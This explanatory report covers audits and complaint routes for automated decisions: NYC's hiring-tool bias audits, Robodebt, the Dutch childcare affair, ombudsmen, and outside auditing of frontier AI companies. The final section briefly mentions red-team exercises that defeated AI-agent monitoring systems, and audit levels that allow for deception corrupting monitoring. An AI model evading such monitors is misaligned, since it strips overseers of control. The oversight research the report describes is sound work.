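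Some questions about AI systems can be checked much as a pollution reading can. In Arkansas, Jacobs's lawyers could check whether the software had applied the state's own rules to her answers, even though people disagreed about how many hours of care she needed. An auditor can also measure how often a system errs on cases with known answers, and a second auditor can repeat the test. The second auditor needs access to the same version, because the developer may have updated the system in the meantime.

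Advance notice is a problem for both kinds of audit. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. A company that knows when an AI audit will take place, or can recognise the auditor's test cases, could make its system behave better than usual during the audit.

Random assignment also requires an authority that can make companies accept an auditor they did not choose, and several auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had more than 30 active audit firms, and more of them wanted to join the trial than it could use. But in each year of the trial, about 30% of the plants in the treatment group filed no audit report, and the worst polluters may have been among those with the most reason not to file.

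## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in late 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. It does not require employers to register the hiring software they use, and nobody knows how many of them need an audit under the law. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, knew which plants had to submit audits, so it could tell when one had not.

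The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

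The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) that employers need not offer one. Candidates who object to the tool may therefore have to apply elsewhere, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the provision as a right to "opt out".

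Some employers objected even to the notice requirement. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, argued in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that waiting 10 business days would prolong staff shortages. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, about 29 per position.

### What the impact ratio measures

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then compares the groups:

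impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

DCWP's rule gives an example of a tool that screens CVs. Three of its seven racial and ethnic groups are shown here.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

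If the tool had selected Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, about 32 more would have gone forward. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

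The ratio does not show whether the tool picks good candidates. Software that selected applicants by coin toss would score close to 1.00 for every large group. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, or compare the tool with the people who would otherwise read the applications. One commenter on DCWP's rule argued that recruiters who scan a CV for ten seconds are biased too, and leave no record of their reasons. A candidate who avoids a tool with a poor ratio could therefore end up with a worse human reviewer.

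Audits of tools that score candidates can also miss disparities between groups, because the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of men and 4% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

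### What the employer decides

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The rule covers a tool if they rely on its output alone, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, a score that counts for 40% of a decision, alongside an interview and a work sample at 30% each, is covered. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer covers the software, and candidates cannot see these weights.

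The employer, or the vendor on its behalf, also chooses the auditor. The rule excludes auditors who helped develop or sell the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But it lets the employer pay the auditor, which is the arrangement that made Gujarat's audits unreliable. A member of the public warned DCWP in January 2023 that auditors might favour large clients.

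The auditor depends on the data it receives. It normally uses records of past applicants, which may come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has never used the tool or if it contributed some of its own data, and the rule sets no minimum amount. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data instead. Most employers lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the model or the data behind it.

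### 18 audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as if they were looking for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its profiles on two job sites. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

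These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent its notices by email, or have an unfavourable audit it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true. Most of the employers studied were ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or shops.

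Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them and two supplied audits. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, so the law had at least some effect on behaviour. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly that company's recruiters treat them.

The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were withholding bad results, but could not prove it. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search, though perhaps only because it had stopped using the tool.

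Publishing a bad audit can be riskier than publishing nothing, because it gives evidence to people who might sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for a single violation that lasts all year is $547,500. In a hypothetical case, an employer estimates a 1% chance of having to pay that fine, so not publishing would cost about $5,500 on average. If publishing would raise the chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit by half a percentage point, it would cost $10,000 on average, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it.

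### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, for a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, though much of that software may be outside the law's scope.

Their results look worse than the earlier ones, with 53% of audits containing at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios (two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations), and a single low ratio puts it in the 53%. Some of the low ratios may also be due to chance in small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

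A good ratio often meant little either, because many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had supplied it. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have. If n members of a group applied, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants are unclassified, the group's true rate lies between

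s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would fall to 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.60. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the women's rate would rise to 63%, higher than the men's 50%.

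By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Test data caused worse problems, although only 16% of reports used it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so their results can't show how the tool treats real people. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

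Pooling makes it hard to tell whose hiring an audit describes. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rule may well allow this, but JetBlue's applicants cannot learn from such a report how the company treats them.

Some companies nonetheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening, but the published audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

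### Complaints about a tool nobody noticed

Under Local Law 144, candidates cannot sue and can only complain to DCWP. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three things they can report: an employer's failure to have an audit done, publish a summary, or give notice. But candidates learn about the tool from the notice, so an employer that doesn't give one also removes the main reason anyone would complain.

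Suppose two employers each use an unaudited tool to reject 1,000 people. The first gives notice, 100 people read it, and five of them look for the audit and complain when they can't find it. The second gives no notice and gets no complaints. An agency that waits for complaints will investigate the first employer, even though the second broke the law in more ways.

Candidates who know about the tool still can't tell whether it is biased. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, it rejects 60 women, ten more than it would have at the men's rate. None of the 60 can tell whether she is one of the ten. A rejected candidate may assume that someone else was better, whereas a patient denied an injection by software knows she has lost something she was due.

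People who do complain may not get through to DCWP. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints by calling 311, the city's general enquiry line, and according to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and produced the HireVue reports described above.

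### One violation or 17

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations, though one company may account for several. The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results.

The difference probably reflects effort more than access, since both reviews started from published audits. DCWP had not followed its own investigation workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. Neither review could show how many employers had wrongly published nothing, because the researchers and campaigners who compiled the list had used the companies' published audits to find them.

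DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But an agency that rarely looks for violations, and whose complaints are misdirected, would have little evidence of violations even if they were common. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, and closer reviews of audits, with demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations.

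DLA Piper expected stricter enforcement and advised employers to consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps such reviews confidential. These reviews could lead employers to correct faulty audits, but people the tools already rejected might never learn about the faults.

### Enforcement since the state's audit

In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law, and the Comptroller later described such actions as rare. DCWP has since become more forceful. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner after the Comptroller's report, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protection,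 and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

DCWP may be able to investigate without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that it did. Two proposed changes to the law would make violations easier to find. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the agency before they use a tool. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. The agency could then treat a missing audit as a violation without first finding out how the employer makes its decisions.

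A bill before the City Council would instead improve how the city handles complaints. Council member Julie Won introduced it on 20 May 2026, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists it as in committee. It would create an office of AI oversight within DCWP, with an online complaint portal and a director who could recommend enforcement or refer cases to other agencies. Because the office would deal with violations of consumer protection law, it might have to pass hiring complaints to someone else.

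Queens Ledger's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* quotes an example of a small business owner who is denied credit because of a risk score she cannot see or challenge. The portal would give her somewhere to complain if she found out the score existed. The director would also have to publish warnings about harmful uses of AI, which might help people like her suspect that one had affected them.

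## Ombudsmen and automated government decisions

The office proposed for New York would take complaints and recommend action, much as ombudsmen already do for government departments. Complaining is free and requires no lawyer, but the department can reject the recommendations. An investigation that misses the main fault can also leave people worse off than if there had been no investigation.

### From complaint to recommendation

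A Polish company was turned down for a European Innovation Council grant and suspected that the outside experts who reviewed its proposal had left the work to AI. On 14 October 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates EU institutions. After her office decided that the complaint fell within its remit and gave grounds for an inquiry, she opened one on 4 February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals* (2026).

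In her opening letter, Anjinho (2026) sent the agency that runs the grants a list of questions for a meeting and gave it two weeks to hand over internal documents. She promised not to show the company anything confidential without the agency's consent. An ombuds body therefore often learns more than it can tell the person who complained.

The agency had asked the experts, and some acknowledged using AI, but only for ancillary tasks. In the decision of 3 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*, Anjinho found insufficient grounds to pursue the company's own case, but she did examine the rules. The European Commission had recently limited experts to using outside AI tools for ancillary tasks and required them to document that use, but they had to hand over the record only if somebody complained. Anjinho suggested that experts provide it routinely, which would help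 applicants who never suspect that AI was involved, like the job applicants in New York who receive no notice.

The inquiry took almost 13 months from complaint to decision, and the company got no new evaluation. Future applicants will benefit if the Commission adopts the suggestion. EU institutions often do. They accepted 78% of the suggestions for improvement that the office made at the end of inquiries in 2025 and 89% of the solutions it proposed during them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). These figures only measure what institutions agreed to, so they don't show whether anyone was better off.

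Some ombuds bodies can also open an inquiry on their own initiative, without a complaint. In 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, used this power to examine how 15 EU agencies deal with staff who leave for private companies. Only seven had rules on conflicts of interest, and four checked whether former staff kept to the restrictions on their new work. Few people outside the agencies could have known enough about these gaps to complain.

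An advocate for the Polish company would have looked for any flaw that could reopen its application. Anjinho, as an impartial investigator, could conclude that the company had no case and still criticise the rules. Impartiality may also make officials more willing to share their files, because the investigator isn't trying to win a court case against them. But a complainant cannot tell an ombuds body which argument to press, and an impartial investigator may give officials too much benefit of the doubt.

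### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS) had each person's reported earnings for every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a year or a whole period of employment. The software spread the tax figure evenly, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. For someone whose tax record covered a full year, the calculation was:

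apparent unreported income in a fortnight = annual income / 26 − income reported for that fortnight

Suppose a casual worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $13,000 in total. For the other 13 fortnights the worker has no shifts, claims benefits and correctly reports earning nothing. Averaging the income over the year assigns $500 to every fortnight, including those 13. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights and a total debt of $2,600, even though the worker owes nothing.

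People could prevent this by entering their actual earnings for each fortnight, if they understood that they needed to and still had the payslips, which could date back to 2010. DHS had previously used its legal powers to get pay records from employers, but under the new system it left this to the people under review. This let it plan about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year when staff did them by hand.

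DHS sent debt notices under the new system to about 127,000 people in 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office told the Parliament of Australia that it received 331 complaints about the debts between November 2016 and March 2017. It had opened an own-motion (own-initiative) investigation on 10 January 2017 in response to the complaints it had already received.

### What the Ombudsman reported

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), describes several people whose debts DHS reduced or eliminated after looking at their actual earnings.

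| Complainant | What went wrong | First debt | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms D | Had payslips but could not work out how to enter fortnightly pay | $2,203 | $332 |
| Mr S | Accepted the annual figure because it was correct | $3,777 | $0 |
| Ms H | Said she had left a job in November, but tax data showed a full year | $5,875 | $0 |
| Ms G | Missed letters in an online account she had set up for health insurance | $2,914 | $610 |
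| Ms B | Letters went to her parents' address | $1,442 | $268 |

Together, these five debts fell by 93%. Glenn chose them as illustrations, so they do not show how often the system was wrong. DHS could not show that either, because it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low. Glenn suggested that DHS test a sizeable sample.

Even so, Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information DHS had when it made each decision. By that standard, Mr S's debt of $3,777 was accurate until he supplied better information. Glenn also rejected a widely quoted 20% error rate. The figure referred to people who explained a discrepancy and turned out to owe nothing, and the share had been similar under the manual system. But it did not count false debts among people who never replied, or who accepted the annual figure as Mr S did.

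The report made eight recommendations, including clearer letters, more help with gathering evidence, and an evaluation before DHS expanded the system. DHS agreed to all of them. In a follow-up report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress". The letters had been a real problem, but improving them did not make averaging lawful.

### What the departments withheld

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, did not mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. The Ombudsman's office later received the 2014 advice in a document that also contained new, more favourable advice.

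An explanation sent with the document claimed that DHS had changed its plans since 2014 and that the earlier advice concerned a different proposal. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, found in 2023 that both claims were false. It also found that officials had deliberately withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the second claim was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

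The Ombudsman's office could have issued formal notices requiring documents or answers, with penalties for refusing. Instead it sent requests, which carried no penalty, according to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Chapter 1*. The Royal Commission thought the office had assumed that public servants would answer in good faith. Glenn's report thanked DHS for its cooperation.

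But the office had itself drafted text about the legality of averaging, then left it out of the final report. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that Glenn took none of the steps available to him to settle the question. The Commission found that his report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and "did more harm than good", because supporters could use it to deflect criticism. Most of the people Robodebt targeted were targeted after early 2017, according to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission.

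Reach was the best met of the five conditions, since individual complaints prompted an investigation of the whole system. Access failed because officials hid documents and the office did not compel their production. The office's competence is harder to judge. It saw that averaging could inflate debts and had doubts about the law, but it did not pursue those doubts to a conclusion. There is no sign that it was working for the departments, so it was not disloyal in the way the Gujarat auditors were, but affected people would have had good reason to feel let down. Remedy failed because the recommendations treated a possibly unlawful calculation as a communication problem.

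Lawyers brought about the change. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. That November the Federal Court ruled for Deanna Amato, a recipient represented by Victoria Legal Aid. The government ended the scheme in 2020 and repaid what it had collected through averaging. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

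The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman, and a power for the office to search departments' records itself. Australia's Auditor-General already searched agencies' computer systems directly. The bill that followed let the Ombudsman's staff inspect electronic records remotely, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Civil Liberties Australia objected that none of this guarantees a tough investigator or a department willing to change its mind. The 2017 investigation supports the concern about investigators, because the office already had compulsory powers and did not use them.

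### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch ombudsman identified an injustice in childcare benefits early, but the tax authority did not correct it. Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. In 2014 the authority stopped paying it to several hundred families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, because it suspected the agency of fraud.

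National Ombudsman Reinier van Zutphen reported on 232 of these families in August 2017. He found that the authority had stopped their money without establishing that each family had done something wrong. It had also failed to tell parents clearly which documents it still needed, and had taken far too long to decide their objections. He recommended that it apologise to the families and compensate them.

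The authority promised to improve its procedures but did not pay the compensation. That March, one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, had concluded in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her memo did not become public until 2020.

Courts gave parents little help for most of this period. If parents could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the entire benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019.

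The authority also used software that learned to score benefit applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Van Zutphen's report was not about that software, because the Eindhoven families had come under suspicion through a fraud team's investigation of their agency. The affair is therefore good evidence about what happens to an ombudsman's findings, but not about how well ombudsmen can examine algorithms.

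The parents, their lawyer Eva González Pérez, journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, applied the pressure that finally worked. An advisory committee recommended compensation for the Eindhoven group in November 2019, and the first payments followed in December, more than two years after van Zutphen's report. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. Tens of thousands of other parents sought redress, and in January 2025 another committee was advising the government on how to speed up the process.

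Van Zutphen had enough access and competence to see what had gone wrong for the 232 families, and he was willing to say so. The remedy failed because nothing obliged the authority to follow his advice. His investigation also covered only a small fraction of the parents affected. If the authority had compensated those 232 families promptly, the rest might have waited even longer for anyone to notice them.

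### AI standards and the right to complain

Anjinho's second AI decision of November 2026 concerned how technical standards for AI are written, which happens long before anyone has an automated decision to complain about. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and the standards spell out how companies can meet them. Private standard-setting bodies write the standards at the Commission's request. A non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission was not doing enough to keep the process open, inclusive and accountable.

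The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Anjinho found no maladministration (poor or improper administration). The Commission had taken steps to hold the standard-setters accountable, and it reviewed the substance of each standard before approving it. She suggested ways to make the standard-setters' procedures more transparent. Her remit covers the Commission but not these private bodies, so she could only encourage the Commission to influence them. The decision came 16 months after the complaint.

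Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, even if they were not affected. But Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that the authority does not have to reply or investigate, and that the Act does not provide for a court to review what it does. The EU's data protection law is stronger because it lets people take legal action against a regulator that fails to enforce it. Some people harmed by AI can use that law instead, provided the system processed their personal data.

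People have a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask about the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help a benefit claimant who knows about the system, but Lazaro Cabrera and Maier warn that authorities and courts could interpret the right more narrowly than lawmakers intended. A clear explanation can also be wrong. DHS could have told Mr S exactly how it calculated his debt without revealing that lawyers doubted the method.

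The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the stated aim of simplifying its implementation, and moved several of its deadlines. In March, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier had found nothing in the proposals then under discussion that would strengthen people's routes to redress. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), both the technical standards and the national arrangements for governing AI were running late. Until a country has a working authority, the right to complain to it is of little use to people there.

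### Complaints written by chatbots

The European Ombudsman's office handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the 2,264 it handled in 2024. The office attributes the rise partly to AI tools that suggest it to people looking for help with the EU administration, though it has not published how many complainants came that way.

This is good for reach, but the office could not expand at the same pace. Its inquiries rose by only 19%, so there was one inquiry for about every seven complaints, down from one for every five or six. According to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*, the office has 75 staff, which works out at about 47 complaints each. Many complaints concern matters outside its mandate, and the office set up an AI taskforce partly to reduce their number. If a chatbot sends someone to the wrong office, that person and everyone else in the queue lose time.

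Belgian ombuds services face a similar increase. In October 2026, 28 of them jointly warned that rigid websites and chatbots were shutting people out, and that many gave up on claiming their rights. The services had received more than 117,000 questions and complaints the previous year, up nearly 10,000 from the year before that, according to The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026). About 71,000 concerned consumer matters such as telecoms, banking and energy, and 36,000 concerned public services. These totals cover every kind of problem, so they do not show how many were caused by automation, and they leave out people who gave up before reaching an ombudsman.

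Business AM's *AI-klachten overbelasten Belgische klanten- en ombudsdiensten* (2026) reported that Belgian ombuds services and company helpdesks were overloaded with AI-written complaints that were too long and full of irrelevant legal jargon. The Flemish Ombuds Service responded by developing a tool that guides people towards short, factual and neutral complaints. Such a tool could help both people who struggle to write and the staff who read their complaints. For automated decisions, it could also ask everyone for the same details, such as the date of the decision and the reason given, which would make repeated errors easier to spot.

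Ombuds bodies can use AI to group similar complaints, and the European office has tested it on routine tasks such as summarising long documents. The office does not let AI decide which complaints are admissible or which to handle first. This limits how much time AI can save, but it avoids the risk that a faulty sorting tool could turn away people complaining about similar tools elsewhere.

### Whether to wait for complaints

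The UK is considering whether its ombuds bodies should look for systemic problems more actively. In March 2026, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which advises on standards in public life, chose this as the subject of its first review. One reason was the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software. Ombudsmen in Wales and Northern Ireland can already open investigations on their own initiative. In a November progress report on its *Ombudsman Review*, the Commission says the evidence suggests that this power has helped uncover poor treatment of vulnerable people who may be unable to complain themselves.

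The review also heard that AI is adding to caseloads in Britain, and it warns against diverting staff from individual complaints to ambitious structural work. In the short run, other people wait longer if an investigator spends a year on one automated system, but a single correction could spare thousands the need to complain. Robodebt suggests that the power to investigate on one's own initiative is not enough by itself, because the Australian Ombudsman used it and still left the central question open. The UK review is due to publish its recommendations in February 2027.

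## Outside auditors of frontier AI companies

Ombudsmen deal mostly with public bodies and have little reach into the companies that build AI models. A small group of outside evaluators tests the most advanced (frontier) models before and after release. But they usually work by invitation, so the company decides whether they can test its models.

### What evaluators do now

METR, a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. It also reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities.

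Among other evaluators, Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on such evaluations.

Most evaluators see roughly what a customer sees. They send questions to a model and study its answers, often for a few days and rarely for more than a few weeks. Without telling the evaluators, the company may update the model halfway through or switch to a weaker version when its servers are busy. Companies often decline to promise that they won't train on the test questions, and a model trained on them may score well next time without being any safer.

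Some outside evaluators get more access than others. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the reasoning the models write out before they act, and review non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and had a say in how METR used that evidence. In 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR said at the time that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

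Evaluators get their money from philanthropy and AI companies. METR accepts free use of companies' models but refuses payment from them for its independent assessments. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive financially without any one company's goodwill, but it would lose access to that company's models.

Tests by the British and American institutes found problems that developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) lists 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent, on how OpenAI had assessed the dangers of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download.

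Companies have reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access to, because thieves can also target an evaluator that holds their secrets. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues argue that none of this yet amounts to frontier AI auditing. They define it as rigorous third-party verification of a company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. They count a general-purpose model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind that of the best models. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that stand to gain from more auditing.

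The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

An accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about a company's other systems. A company may run many versions of a model, including internal ones with fewer safeguards. Suppose it has 20 systems and one has a serious fault. An auditor who examines five at random has a 75% chance of missing it, and that chance rises if the company steers the auditor towards its best-behaved products.

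A system can also change after its audit, when the company connects a new tool or relaxes a filter. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. A company can protect its public product well while leaving the model itself exposed to thieves, who could run it without the safeguards.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it decides to release a model. When they surveyed the field in December 2025, they knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Most evaluations also covered a system at a single point in time, and nobody updated them when the system changed.

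### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
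| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside several systems, decision records, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
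| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, data and relevant staff | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

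The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026, and METR's later work at four companies has some AAL-2 features, such as access to internal models. The two highest levels need technology that does not exist yet, including reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing power.

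A level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Customers could easily miss this distinction. Many people believe a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although the auditor promises only reasonable assurance, and a company that advertises its AAL-2 audit might benefit from a similar mistake.

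Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Auditors would revisit slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in between. If a company changed something an audit had relied on, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had checked the change.

### Who would keep the auditors honest

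Banning payment that depends on the result would not remove the repeat-business problem seen in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they examine, that audit firms keep consulting separate, and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

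Accounting's rules on dependence on a single client fit the AI industry badly. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, but there are few frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors could also take on other work.

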